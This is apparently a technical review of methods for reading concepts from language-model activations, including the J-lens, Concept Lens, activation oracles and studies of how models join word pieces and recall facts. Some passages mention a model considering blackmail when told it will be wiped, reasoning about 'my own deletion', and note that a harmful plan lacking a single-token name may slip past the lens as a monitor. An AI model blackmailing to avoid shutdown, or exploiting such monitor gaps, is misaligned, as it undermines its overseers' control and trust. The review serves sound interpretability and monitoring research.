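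The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, corrects for the difference. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, define it as

$$J_\ell = \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{prompts},\; t \le t'} \frac{\partial z_{t'}}{\partial x_{\ell,t}}, \qquad \text{lens}(x) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell\, x)\big)$$

The derivative measures how a small change to $x_{\ell,t}$, the vector at layer ℓ and position *t*, would shift $z_{t'}$, the final layer's vector at position *t′*. The researchers average it over positions and 1,000 prompts to get one matrix per layer. Averaging removes effects specific to a single prompt and leaves what the vector tends to make the model output. Because *t′* can be any later position, a word can rank high even if the model will not output it next, or at all.

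With this lens, the team could read concepts at unrelated token positions. They told Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting that hung crookedly. At the token "ook" in "crookedly", the top word across a range of layers was "orange". A concept can therefore be represented far from any token that names it, and a search limited to the last token of a name would miss it there.

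The J-lens reads only part of what a vector contains. Gurnee and colleagues split vectors for various concepts into a part explained by a few J-lens directions, which made up 6–7% of the variance, and a remainder. When they asked the model to think of an item and swapped the first part for another item's, the new item entered the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder did this in only 5%. The lens seems to pick out what the model is ready to report, but a concept missing from the readout may still be in the remainder.

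### Why the lens stops at one token

$W_U$ has one row for each vocabulary token, so the J-lens has one direction for each token and none for phrases. Directions for phrases are hard to add because the probability of writing "injection" as the second half of "prompt injection" depends on having written "prompt" first, and we cannot compute its derivative without first generating "prompt".

The first main limitation the researchers list is that the lens's vocabulary contains only single tokens. "Prompt injection" appears as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to notice that they belong together. When a model considers blackmail, the list contains "black" and "ext", presumably the start of "extortion". "Photosynthesis" appears as "phot". In an arithmetic problem, the lens could show multiplying by two as "doubled", but no single token means "adding seven", and that step did not appear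 in the readout.

A fragment such as "black" doesn't identify the full concept, which could be a black hole, black coffee or blackmail. Combining the scores of a word's pieces did not help. In tests on concepts of one to four tokens, the J-lens did well on the shortest but much worse as they grew longer. Gurnee and colleagues add that a harmful plan whose key concept has no single-token name might not show up clearly, which matters for using the lens as a monitor.

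Their second limit, that the readout is a flat list, would remain even with a perfect vocabulary. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show whether the model has connected the number to the legs or the legs to the spider. Experiments on binding, the way models attach properties to the right things, use other methods to study these connections.

### Template Lens and Oracle Lens

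Gurnee and colleagues tried two extensions. Template Lens starts from a list of about 12,700 common words. For each word *w*, Claude writes short passages that lead up to it and stop just before it would appear. The researchers run the model on these passages and average the vectors at the final position to get $\mu_w$. They then compute

$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu)$$

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance over all the passages and λ is a small stabilising constant. The result is the direction that best separates contexts where the model is about to say *w* from contexts where it is not. On "blackmail" and "photosynthesis", Template Lens gave the whole word where the J-lens gave a fragment, and its accuracy stayed roughly constant as concepts grew from one token to four.

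The vectors also have causal effects. When asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, the model answers "Russian", and swapping Tchaikovsky's template for Beethoven's changes the answer to "German". Because the method learns from what tends to come next, it sometimes picks up the final answer instead of the intermediate concept. A few words also rank high almost everywhere, so the team removes them. Someone also has to list every phrase beforehand.

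Oracle Lens describes an activation in phrases, which keep together what the J-lens lists separately. The researchers train one model to map any phrase to a template vector, then freeze that model. They use reinforcement learning to train a second model, the oracle, to propose phrases whose vectors add up to the activation under study. The oracle's phrases included "blackmail him by revealing" for the blackmail scenario and "delete keys while iterating" for a piece of faulty code.

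The oracle's phrases resembled the upcoming text at most tokens, but more often commented on the situation at boundaries such as full stops and line breaks. One email in the blackmail scenario announced that an AI system was due to be wiped, and a phrase at that email's timestamp read "This would be equivalent to my own deletion". A researcher who reads only the last token of each name would probably miss most of this commentary.

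### Concept Lens

Template Lens needs a list and Oracle Lens needs two extra trained models. Concept Lens, the method that Gong and colleagues used on the event-horizon prompt, aims for whole phrases with much less preparation. It works in three steps:

1. **Propose.** The J-lens ranks tokens for the vector under study. In the event-horizon example, "black" comes eighth. The method takes tokens from several parts of the ranking as possible first tokens, shows each to the model together with the original prompt, and lets the model complete a concept.
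2. **Derive.** The model reads a fixed text that asks it to remember the candidate, say "black hole", and then continues with "The capital of France is Paris." The method takes the vectors from that unrelated sentence, subtracts the usual vector at each position, and forms a weighted average.
3. **Score.** The method passes the average and the original vector through the lens and compares their directions. Single tokens get a score on the same scale, so "black hole" has to compete with "black".

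In symbols, the second step computes

$$v_C = \sum_t \alpha_t\,\big(h_t(C) - \mu_t\big)$$

for a candidate *C*, with weights $\alpha_t$ that the researchers set once per model using single-token words. Because the model reads the phrase in order, "black hole" and "hole black" can get different vectors. If the vector under study comes from another layer, the method looks for the vector at that layer whose effect through the lens is closest to that of $v_C$.

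Split words give the cleanest test because there is a known right answer. Gong and colleagues took 500 words that are single tokens in all five of their models, split each in two ("air" and "port"), and derived a vector from the pieces. In 98.0–99.8% of cases, the closest of the 500 whole-word directions was the original word's. The figure was at most 66.8% when they used only the first piece or the average of both. So the model has put the pieces of the word together by the time it reads the sentence about France.

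Their main test, which is harder, has 2,400 fill-in-the-blank prompts like the event-horizon one. A prompt counts as a success if the concept ranks among the top ten entries at any layer in a middle band. Averaged over the five models, Concept Lens succeeded on 36.6% of prompts with the J-lens and 54.5% with the R-lens, a variant that reads early layers better. Template Lens, with a list three times the original length, succeeded on 21.7%.

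Most failures happen in the first step. The table gives the R-lens results, and its last column shows the results when the researchers add the right concept to the candidates by hand.

| Model | Right concept among the candidates | Right concept in the top ten | In the top ten when added by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.6% | 61.9% | 95.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 60.8% | 52.6% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 65.6% | 55.7% | 90.5% |
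| Qwen3.6-27B | 43.0% | 40.3% | 90.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.5% | 61.8% | 81.8% |

Template Lens has the same problem in a worse form, since its list contained only 25.7% of the concepts.

Gong and colleagues report that Concept Lens takes about 0.1 hours to set up for Qwen3.6-27B on one A100 processor if a lens already exists. They report 20–30 hours for Template Lens, plus $1,500–$2,000 for generated text, and estimate 2,000–4,000 hours for Oracle Lens.

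### How much Concept Lens reads from the vector

The proposal step shows the model the original prompt, so the model could work out "black hole" from the description regardless of what the vector contains. On Qwen3.6-27B, removing the lens's first-token clue so that the model guessed from the prompt alone raised the share of prompts with the right candidate from 43.0% to 61.7%.

The method relies on the scoring step to pick out the right concept, and there is good evidence that it does. When the researchers kept the candidates fixed but replaced each vector with one from a paired prompt about another concept, the share of right concepts in the top ten fell from 60.5% to 3.9% in Llama-3.3-70B. They also removed one concept's direction from the model's vectors and added the paired concept's direction. In 16–59% of trials, depending on the model and lens, the paired concept's answer entered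 the top ten and the original answer left it. Template Lens vectors had this effect in at most 10% of trials, and random vectors in under 2%.

On Llama-3.3-70B, Concept Lens did only slightly better than plain text prediction. For prompts where the right concept was already a candidate, the lens ranked it in the top ten 90.0% of the time, compared with 88.1% when candidates were ranked by the model's own estimate of each phrase's probability. Some of this difference may arise because the lens gets to use its best layer for each prompt, while the probability has no layers to choose from.

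Success also depends on the wording of the prompt. When Gong and colleagues rephrased some of the prompts as questions or instructions, Qwen3-14B's success rate with the J-lens was at most 4.2%, compared with 31.5% on the main test. Gemma-3-12B stayed above 40% for all the rewordings. Gong and colleagues suggest that Qwen3-14B may not reliably form the concept under those wordings. That could be true, but without an independent record of what the model represents, a missing concept can't be distinguished from a failed readout.

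The most direct test of composition uses 37 pairs of concepts that share a first token. A pair counts as separated only if each concept beats the other on its own prompt. Concept Lens separated 22 pairs in Llama-3.1-8B, 26 in Gemma-3-12B and 19 in Qwen3-14B, while averaging each phrase's token directions separated 18, 7 and 7. In Gemma, the derived vectors clearly contain more than the parts. In Llama, the difference is only four pairs. Passing the test also doesn't require a composed concept, since "hole" alone is enough to tell "black hole" from "black coffee".

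### Descriptions in free text

Other methods use a language model to describe a vector in ordinary prose. Patchscopes inserts the vector into a different prompt, in place of a dummy word, and the same model continues the text. No one has to list phrases beforehand, and the description can be as long as necessary.

The weakness is that a language model writes plausible text whether or not the vector supports it. *Faithful-Patchscopes* (2026) tests this with objects in unusual colours. For example, if the source text mentions a blue banana, the researchers insert the vector from "banana" into a question that asks whether the colour is yellow or blue, and count how often the model gives the colour in the text. They found that familiar associations can override what the vector contains, so the model may answer "yellow" because bananas usually are, even if the vector encodes blue.

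Related concepts can also be hard to tell apart. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that "Paris" and "cities" probably overlap inside a model, so a vector for one may produce a description of the other. The researchers' remedy is to repeat the injection hundreds of times and look for the exact word, assuming that a vector for "cities" would rarely yield "Paris" repeatedly.

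Newer methods train a model to read vectors. *Activation Oracles* (2025) builds on LatentQA, an earlier method that trains a model to take another model's vectors as input and answer questions about them. A natural language autoencoder trains two models together, one to describe a vector in words and the other to rebuild the vector from that description. This training rewards informative descriptions, but they need not be true, because, as Gurnee and colleagues note, the second model can learn to use invented details. They expect fewer inventions from Oracle Lens because its reconstructing model stays frozen, though it also recovers much less of the vector.

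False positives can make a method look accurate. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether descriptions could reveal which word researchers had trained a model on. For one Qwen model, "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions of models trained on some other word. The method therefore seemed especially good at detecting "book", and only a count across unrelated models exposed the problem.

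Different tools for reading activations can also give different descriptions of the same vector. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an activation oracle and an autoencoder described the same activations, and their descriptions shared only a minority of their concepts. Both could be correct but incomplete, so neither should be treated as a full list of what the model represents.

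An audit by Gurnee and colleagues shows how hard such disagreements are to settle. An AI investigator judged claims about what Claude was representing in six transcripts, using either autoencoder descriptions or J-lens lists. In one transcript, Claude answered an English message in Russian. According to the descriptions, Claude represented the user as Russian before the message gave any cue, but the J-lens showed no Russian-related words that early. The investigator with the J-lens lost points as a result, but the answer key came from the autoencoder study. Either the lens missed a concept that takes a phrase to express, or the autoencoder description was wrong.

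Some remedies make free-text methods more like Concept Lens. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) notes that oracles give no indication of confidence in their answers, and compares five ways to estimate it on models trained to hide a secret word. When an auditor could list the possible words in advance, scoring each one directly gave the highest accuracy on all four oracles. This works only if the right word is on the list, which is also a limitation of Concept Lens.

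Other work makes the description easier to check. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) reconstruct the source text from the vector, then have a separate model answer questions about the reconstructed text, which a person can also inspect. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) breaks descriptions into individual claims and checks whether the source supports each one. This check should catch invented details about the input, but it probably helps less with a concept that the model inferred and the text never states.

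### The same readout by two routes

Even a lens that worked perfectly would not show how the model reached a concept, because its only input is the resulting vector. Suppose it reported *black hole* at the end of both a prompt that contains the words "black hole" and the event-horizon prompt, which does not. The model had to combine "black" and "hole" in the first prompt, but it must have reached the concept from words like "gravity" and "light" in the second.

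Template Lens builds its vector for a word entirely from passages in which the word never appears, so a match cannot show that the model combined that word's tokens. Concept Lens starts from the tokens but takes its measurements later, in the sentence about France. Its near-perfect score on split words is strong evidence that the model joined "air" and "port", but this could have happened at "port" in layer 3 or layer 12, or partly at the words that follow. One head or twenty could have carried the information.

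Swapping concepts also doesn't show how the model builds a multi-token concept. When replacing Tchaikovsky with Beethoven changes "Russian" to "German", later layers evidently use the composer's identity, but the experiment starts from a vector that is already built. Studying how the model builds it requires changing one part, such as what "air" contributes at the position of "port", and checking whether the representation of the whole concept changes too. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that, for their own lens, "further work is required to explain how those contents arrive there".

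## How subword pieces are joined into words

Busigin and Pinter ran this kind of experiment on split words, and their results are the strongest evidence so far that composition can be localised. They studied detokenisation, in which the model joins word pieces into a representation of the whole word. They used words such as "table" that the model can also read as a single token.

Language models can perform well even when text is split in unusual ways. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and Ahia (2025) randomly split benchmark questions into tokens that the tokenizer would not have chosen, and instruction-tuned models kept up to 93.4% of their normal performance. The models must therefore have some way to join the pieces, even in combinations that rarely appeared in training.

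### Earlier evidence

Researchers studying translation models were the first to notice attention heads that seemed specialised for joining subword pieces. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) calls them subword joiner heads, because they attend only to earlier pieces of the current word, and notes that large language models have them too. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, describe one in the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. At the last token of a four-token word, this head attends most strongly to the first token. They proposed detokenisation as the first of four stages of processing, partly because deleting the first layer ruined the models' predictions while deleting a middle layer did little harm. This evidence is only suggestive, since deleting the first layer also disrupts much else.

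Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) gave a fuller account in *From Tokens to Words*, based mostly on Llama-2-7B. They split single-token words into two to five pieces and compared the vector at the last piece with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. At layer 15, the closest embedding belonged to the original word more than 80% of the time. Words that the tokenizer always splits have no embedding of their own, so the team tested them by inserting the last piece's vector into a prompt that had the model repeat a word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model produced the right word in 64% of cases. For 22.6% of the words, it failed with vectors from every layer.

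Kaplan and colleagues also studied how the model combines the pieces of a word. In the first two or three layers, the second piece of a two-token word attends to the first piece much more than an ordinary word attends to the word before it. This attention then falls by up to 90%. A few layers later, some MLPs add vectors that resemble the whole word's embedding. Removing those additions, in about 5% of layers, cut the share of words recovered from 85% to 18%, while removing the same number of randomly chosen additions made little difference.

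That test is a little circular, because a vector will naturally point less toward a word once whatever pointed toward it is removed. A second test avoids this problem by measuring whether the model can recall a fact. The team split country names in two and asked the model for each country's capital. It answered correctly 88% of the time, compared with 41% after the targeted removal and 74% after a random one. They concluded that attention gathers the pieces and that MLPs then retrieve the word from an internal lexicon.

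Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, studied the attention half of this account without running the model at all. In the smallest GPT-2, they divided each first-layer attention score into terms that depend on the tokens, on their positions, or on both. For a current token with embedding $e_i$ and an earlier one with embedding $e_j$, the token term is

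$$T_{ij} = \frac{e_i\, W_{QK}\, e_j^{\top}}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_j}$$

where $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices and the σs come from normalisation. They set the current token to "iens" and ranked all 50,257 candidates for the earlier one. In head 7, "_sap" came first and "Al" second, which give "sapiens" and "Aliens". Across the vocabulary, this head's scores matched the pairs that occur together in web text better than any other head's, with an AUROC of 0.88 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The position terms favour nearby tokens, so the head tends to pick a likely partner that is also close by.

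A head's weights show which tokens it would attend to, but not how much the model relies on the information it gets from them. Kaplan and colleagues intervened on MLPs, but their evidence about attention was only correlational. Neither study shows exactly what information attention moves between tokens, or how much attention and MLPs each contribute to joining the pieces.

### Canonicity

To measure whether a model has joined a word correctly, Busigin and Pinter compare two runs. In one the model reads the whole word as a single token, and in the other it reads the pieces. Canonicity is the cosine similarity between the two resulting vectors near the end of the network:

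$$\text{canonicity} = \cos\!\big(h^{(30)}_{\text{last piece}},\; h^{(30)}_{\text{whole word}}\big)$$

Layer numbers start at zero, so layer 30 is the second-to-last of Llama-2-7B's 32 layers and layer 1 is the second block. A score of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction.

The score depends heavily on where the word is split. After ad|vanced, the model predicts continuations such as "technology", just as it does after the intact word. After advance|d, it predicts "raft" and "iet", apparently because it treats the "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet". Splits in the top fifth for canonicity led to the same most likely next token as the whole word 78% of the time, compared with 24% for splits in the bottom fifth.

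Canonicity measures how closely a model's representation of a split word matches its representation of the intact word. Busigin and Pinter acknowledge that a model could represent a split word in some other usable way and still score badly. But the link between canonicity and next-token predictions suggests that this doesn't happen often.

### Pairs that share a piece

The study chooses its comparisons cleverly. Each pair contains two words that share a piece, one whose pieces the model joins well and one whose pieces it joins badly.

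In one set of word pairs, both words end in the same piece. For example, Llama-2 reconstructs "poor" from po|or (canonicity 0.91) but largely fails to reconstruct "error" from err|or (0.48). The vector at "or" starts out identical in both runs, so only attention to the first piece can make it differ later.

In the other set, both words in a pair start with the same piece. For example, the model joins fo|lder well (0.94) and fo|od badly (0.51). Since the model is causal, the vector at "fo" is identical in both runs at every layer, so any head that attends to it reads the same content. The difference must come from the second piece and from what the model does with it. But the second piece also affects how strongly each head attends to "fo", so Busigin and Pinter checked the output of layer 1's attention at the second piece. It was nearly the same within these pairs, with an average cosine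 similarity of 0.95, compared with 0.74 for words with different first pieces.

They then patched from the successful word into the failed one. For example, they took the attention output at "or" in the po|or run, put it into the err|or run, and measured how close the final vector came to the one for "poor". Patching layer 1's attention output raised average similarity to the successful word from 0.44 to 0.69. An unpatched successful split scores 0.91, so the patch closed 53% of the gap.

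| Component patched at the last piece | Gap closed when the first piece differs (poor, error) | Gap closed when the first piece is shared (folder, food) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, layer 1 | 53% | 1% |
| MLP, layer 1 | Under 28% (the MLP peak, at layer 2, is 28%) | 53% |

Patching layer 1's attention had a larger effect than patching any other single component when the first piece differed. The same patch had almost no effect when the first piece was shared, as expected if attention carries information about that piece.

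The attention patch also raised agreement between the model's predictions and the intact word's most likely next token from 3.5% to 27.6%, compared with 60.4% for successful splits. A patch from an unrelated word raised it only to 3.9%.

Early attention also reads from the previous token in ordinary text, so Busigin and Pinter tried the same intervention on two-word sequences such as "the cat" and "a cat". On a measure that works for both cases, it closed 6.2% of the gap for these sequences and 50.8% for split words. The control is useful, but "the" and "a" hardly change what "cat" means. Testing pairs like "black hole" and "small hole" would show whether the effect is specific to word pieces or occurs whenever two tokens form a unit.

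All these percentages come from pairs of words whose canonicity differed by at least 0.30. They cover clear successes and failures, and the pattern may be less consistent for a typical split word.

### A weak signal from three heads

Most of the attention effect comes from three of the 32 heads in layer 1. Patching head 27 alone closed 17% of the gap, and heads 24 and 28 together closed 7%. Patching all three at once closed 39%, well above the 24% expected from adding their separate effects, so testing heads one at a time would underestimate their combined effect. The rest of the 53% attention effect was spread thinly over other heads, which could be attention superposition.

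The effect comes almost entirely from the values that the heads read at the first piece. Patching their queries, keys or attention patterns changed very little. The heads attend to the first piece in both runs, but the content they read there differs.

That content only slightly resembles the finished word. Busigin and Pinter found an average cosine similarity of 0.053 between the three heads' outputs and the embedding of the intact word, against −0.01 for the other heads. Squaring 0.053 gives about 0.003, so only around 0.3% of the output's squared length lies along the word's direction. This component is small but useful, since its size correlates moderately (0.52) with how well the model joins the word.

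Head 27 sends information about a word's first piece, and the whole word is represented only after something combines this with the second piece. Across all the pairs of words that share a first piece, such as "folder" and "food", the head's outputs for the two words have an average cosine similarity of 0.998. They would be unlikely to be so similar if the head represented whole words. Patching alone can be misleading here, because the head's output moves err|or toward "poor", and a researcher who saw only that result might conclude that the head represents "poor".

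This is much more specific than most localisation claims because it identifies the layer, the heads, the position they read from and the position they write to. It also shows that changing one piece's contribution along that route changes the word in the predicted direction, though no single head represents the whole word.

### What the MLP adds

The MLPs at the last piece seem to combine the pieces into a word. When Busigin and Pinter removed the layer-1 MLP's output there, canonicity dropped from 0.95 to 0.78. Removing the layer-0 MLP caused a similar drop, while removing any single MLP after layer 3 left canonicity above 0.93.

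The 53% in the table does not settle whether the MLP output from the fo|lder run carries the joined word "folder" or just the piece "lder", which the fo|od run lacks. Patching from ho|lder could distinguish these possibilities because it also ends in "lder", whereas patching from an unrelated word can't.

The po|or pairs provide some of the missing evidence. Both words in a pair end in "or", so whatever an MLP patch transfers between them must depend on the first piece. At layer 2, such a patch closed 28% of the gap. The MLPs' output at the last piece therefore depends on both pieces, as it must if the MLPs join them.

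Busigin and Pinter disagree with Kaplan and colleagues about how the MLP joins subword pieces into words. They multiplied the layer-1 MLP's output by factors from 0 to 4. Canonicity rose smoothly up to the output's normal strength, then declined. They argue that this rules out a discrete lookup, which should show a threshold or a step. I don't think it does, because they scaled the output. If the MLP had looked up a stored vector for "folder", scaling that vector would also have changed canonicity smoothly. Varying the strength of the signal going into the MLP would be a better test.

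The amount of work left for the MLP may also depend on the model family. Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025), in *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models*, ran the two pieces of each word through a model separately and added the resulting vectors. They then tested whether one rotation, fitted on 2,745 English words, would map the sums for 687 other words onto the vectors for the intact words. This worked well at most depths in Gemma 2 and Aya Expanse. In Llama 3 it worked only moderately, and only at the embedding layer, unless the model had read both pieces in the same input. Llama 3 therefore depends more than the other two models on processing the pieces together.

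How well the model joins a word's pieces is largely settled in the early layers. A linear probe on the last piece's vector after layer 2 distinguished the best-joined fifth of splits from the worst-joined fifth with an AUROC of 0.94. A probe trained and tested on split words in Wikipedia sentences reached 0.97. A developer could use such a probe to flag words that the model is about to misread.

### Relays in longer words

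When a word has more than two pieces, information from the first piece has to move further to reach the last. Busigin and Pinter split words into as many as six pieces and compared pairs that differ only in the first, such as ant|ic|ipa|tion and part|ic|ipa|tion. They patched the whole vector at the last piece, layer by layer, and recorded the first layer at which this closed 80% of the gap. That was layer 2 for words of two pieces, layer 5 for three and layer 6 for six.

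This test shows when enough information has reached the last piece, which may be before the model has finished joining the word. The vector could still hold the pieces separately, as in model B of the earlier toy example. The test does show that distance matters. In three-piece words that differed only in the middle piece, the patch reached 80% at layer 3 instead of layer 5.

The middle positions help pass the information along. To test this, Busigin and Pinter took a successful run and replaced the vector at a middle position with the one from the failed run. The token there is the same in both runs, so the replacement changes only what that position has picked up from the first piece. Canonicity at the last piece fell, and each position mattered only within a window of two or three layers. The window shifted about one layer later for each step to the right, as expected if the signal moves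 along the word.

Replacing all the middle positions at once lowered canonicity by up to 9% in three-piece words and 21% in five-piece words. In the five-piece words, this drop was 1.6 times the sum of the drops from replacing each position separately. The relays evidently can partly compensate for one another, so testing them one at a time understates the importance of each, as it does with the three heads. A map that shows only a direct connection from the first piece to the last would omit part of the mechanism.

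In *Defragmenting Language Models*, Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026) found what may be the same process in words that the tokenizer normally splits. For example, it splits the name "Layla" into "L", "ay" and "la". The researchers inserted internal vectors from these tokens into a prompt that asks for repetition. They could read "Lay" at the middle token in the first layer, and "Layla" at the last token by the fifth. They saw similar step-by-step merging in several languages, including Gujarati. The relays may therefore pass on partly joined words as well as the first piece, though this readout doesn't show that later positions use them.

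### Positional encoding

Busigin and Pinter repeated their tests on twelve models from eight families, with between 410 million and 7.1 billion parameters. In all twelve, attention first moves information from the earlier piece to the last one, and the MLPs' contribution peaks during or just after this step. The number of layers involved varies a lot and is associated with how the model encodes position.

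Rotary encoding, or RoPE, rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position, so that a head's attention score reflects how far apart two tokens are. ALiBi lowers attention scores in proportion to distance. Older models add a learned vector for each absolute position, and their heads must compute distances from these vectors. For seven of the models, the table gives the first layer at which patching the last piece closes 80% of the gap.

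| Model | Positional encoding | Two pieces | Three pieces | Four pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | Rotary | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Llama-2-7B | Rotary | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Pythia-1B | Rotary | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| BLOOM-7B1 | ALiBi | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | Learned | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| GPT-2 XL | Learned | 7 | 14 | 17 |
| OPT-6.7B | Learned | 10 | 13 | 14 |

The models don't divide this way by size, depth, tokenizer or training data. GPT-J and GPT-Neo, for example, share a tokenizer and a training set but fall on opposite sides of the divide. Busigin and Pinter suggest, but have not tested, that a head with direct access to relative position can pick out the previous token in one step, while the older design needs several layers. The twelve models also differ in many ways at once, so a firmer answer would require training the same model with different position encodings.

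Kamoda and colleagues found that the first layer of small GPT-2 favours close and related tokens, and suggested that this layer alone may capture the main mechanism for joining pieces. In GPT-2 Large and XL, however, patching the last piece's vector after layer 1 closes only 2.3% of the gap. It seems more likely that a head can be well suited to finding a word's other pieces without having much effect on whether the model joins them than that small GPT-2 differs from the larger models, though it could.

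Attributing the joining of word pieces to layer 1 is therefore supported only for Llama-2-7B and some related models. In other models, the two stages occur in the same order, but the pieces are joined at a different layer.

### Words the tokenizer always splits

The main limit of the method is that it needs a single-token version of every word for comparison. Rare words, technical terms and most proper names have no such version, so Busigin and Pinter had to leave them out, although these words depend most on detokenisation in practice.

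Recognizing an artificially split word may also be a different task from recognizing one that is normally split. In ordinary text, "table" would almost always have been a single token for Llama-2, so recognizing it from ta|ble may resemble correcting a typo. The model can correct some typos too. When Kaplan and colleagues introduced typos that broke single-token words into pieces, the vector at the last piece matched the correctly spelled word about 40% of the time. The model has many chances to learn the exact sequence of a word that is always split the same way, and it might store such words differently.

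Some evidence suggests that early attention within a word also matters when the word is split into more than two pieces. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave three newer models text split into single characters. When they blocked attention between characters of the same original token in the first five layers, fewer of those tokens were readable from the internal vectors in all three models. Accuracy also fell much more when they blocked this attention from an early layer onward than when they started at a later layer. They did not identify the heads responsible.

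However, their recovery score is an imperfect guide to how much accuracy a model loses. On one set of science questions, Qwen2.5-7B recovered 53.8% of the original tokens and lost only 2.3 points of accuracy, while Llama-3.2-3B recovered 69.9% and lost 35.8 points. Either Qwen represents many words in a form that the score doesn't capture, or it needs fewer of them.

Another gap is that Busigin and Pinter used only English words. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) reports that tolerance for unusual splits varies widely between languages, models and tasks. The languages that depend most on detokenisation are often written in non-Latin scripts. Mehta and colleagues calculate that Qwen3's tokenizer needs about ten times as many tokens for a text in Odia, a language of eastern India, as for the same text in English.

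The first step may be similar for some names, judging by GPT-2's weights. Head 7, which links "iens" to "_sap", also gives high scores to "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael" when the current token is "Jackson". A head that moves information about "Michael" to the position of "Jackson" would combine the pieces, but the model would still have to identify which person they name.

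## Names, idioms and phrases

In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) studied how a model gets from the tokens of a name to the facts it has stored about the person. In their account, as with split words, early attention gathers the tokens and MLPs process the result. They found the MLP step much harder to explain than the attention step.

### From an athlete's name to a sport

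The team, at Google DeepMind, gave Pythia-2.8B prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" for 1,500 athletes in baseball, basketball and American football. Many people share each part of such a name, so the model usually needs the whole name to answer. The researchers kept only athletes for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50%, partly to exclude lucky guesses. They found three stages:

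1. Attention in layers 0 and 1 copies the earlier tokens of the name to its last token.
2. The MLPs in layers 2 to 6 turn these tokens into a representation from which a linear map can read the sport.
3. Later attention heads, above all head 20 in layer 16, copy the sport to the end of the prompt.

In the second post in the Google DeepMind series, the team simplified each stage. Replacing the third stage with a fixed linear map, built from the weights of head 20, still gave the right sport for 98% of the athletes. The team then also removed the text before the name and disabled attention from layer 2 onwards. Accuracy was 85% when they read the sport after layer 6, and up to 94% when they included more MLPs. So the model looks up the sport when it reads the name, whether or not a question about sport follows.

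For names of two tokens, the first stage is close to plain addition:

$$x_{\text{name}} \approx e_{\text{first}}(\text{Michael}) + e_{\text{last}}(\text{Jordan}) + \text{constant}$$

First names and surnames have separate tables of vectors, so "Duncan" as a first name differs from "Duncan" as a surname. But a linear readout of the sum of a first-name vector and a surname vector can only add a score for the first name to a score for the surname. Suppose a readout for actors gives Adam Driver and Will Smith higher scores than the economist Adam Smith. The scores of Adam Driver and Will Smith have the same total as those of Adam Smith and the invented "Will Driver", so Will Driver must score higher than both real actors. With thousands of names, such constraints soon conflict. Recognising particular combinations therefore requires a nonlinear step, which the MLPs provide in this circuit.

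How they do so remains unclear. Several MLPs perform the lookup together, building on one another's output, and the team could not trace it to particular neurons (units inside an MLP) or even to one layer. The experiments ruled out the simplest hypothesis, that individual neurons detect "Michael" and "Jordan" together and directly output everything the model knows about the athlete.

Nanda and colleagues concluded that there may be no interpretable steps to find. No rule leads from an athlete's name to a sport, so a network can memorise the pairs without computing meaningful intermediate steps. They recommended treating the resulting representation as a "multi-token embedding" and studying what it contains rather than how the model computes it. The argument is reasonable for pure memorisation, but it only removes a reason to expect interpretable steps, and the team said they could not rule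 them out. Nanda later called the results "fairly negative" and took them as a reason to move away from trying to fully reverse-engineer models.

### Subject enrichment

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) had already described a similar process for facts in general. In that account, early MLPs add many of a subject's attributes to the vector at its last token, a step called subject enrichment. Attention in later layers then extracts the attribute needed to complete the prompt. Beckmann and Queloz explain how an MLP could add an attribute in the simplest case. If one unit responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, a single large weight is enough to add "in San Francisco" whenever that unit is active.

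Later work supports the general picture but finds that the components differ between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho et al., 2025) applied causal tracing to 17 models. In GPT and Llama models, restoring early MLPs at the subject's last token did most to recover the answer. In Qwen models and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, restoring early attention did more. The researchers therefore suggest that the Qwen-based models store facts mainly in attention.

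Another possible explanation is that attention combines the name's tokens and an MLP retrieves the facts. The noise in causal tracing corrupts the entire name, so restoring early attention at the last token also restores information about the earlier tokens. In a further test, Choe and colleagues blocked attention outright and again found that it mattered, but blocking it also keeps information about the rest of the name from reaching the last token.

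The most direct challenge to the "no particular neurons" conclusion comes from a Qwen model. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, searched for "entity cells", single MLP neurons that respond to one person, place or organisation. They ran prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", measured every neuron at the last token of the name, and ranked the neurons by

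$$S = \frac{(\text{mean of } z)^2}{\text{standard deviation of } z}$$

where *z* is the neuron's activation relative to its usual level. A neuron scores highly if it is strongly active in all the prompts. In Qwen2.5-7B, the top neuron was in layers 0 to 5 for 99% of 200 well-known entities.

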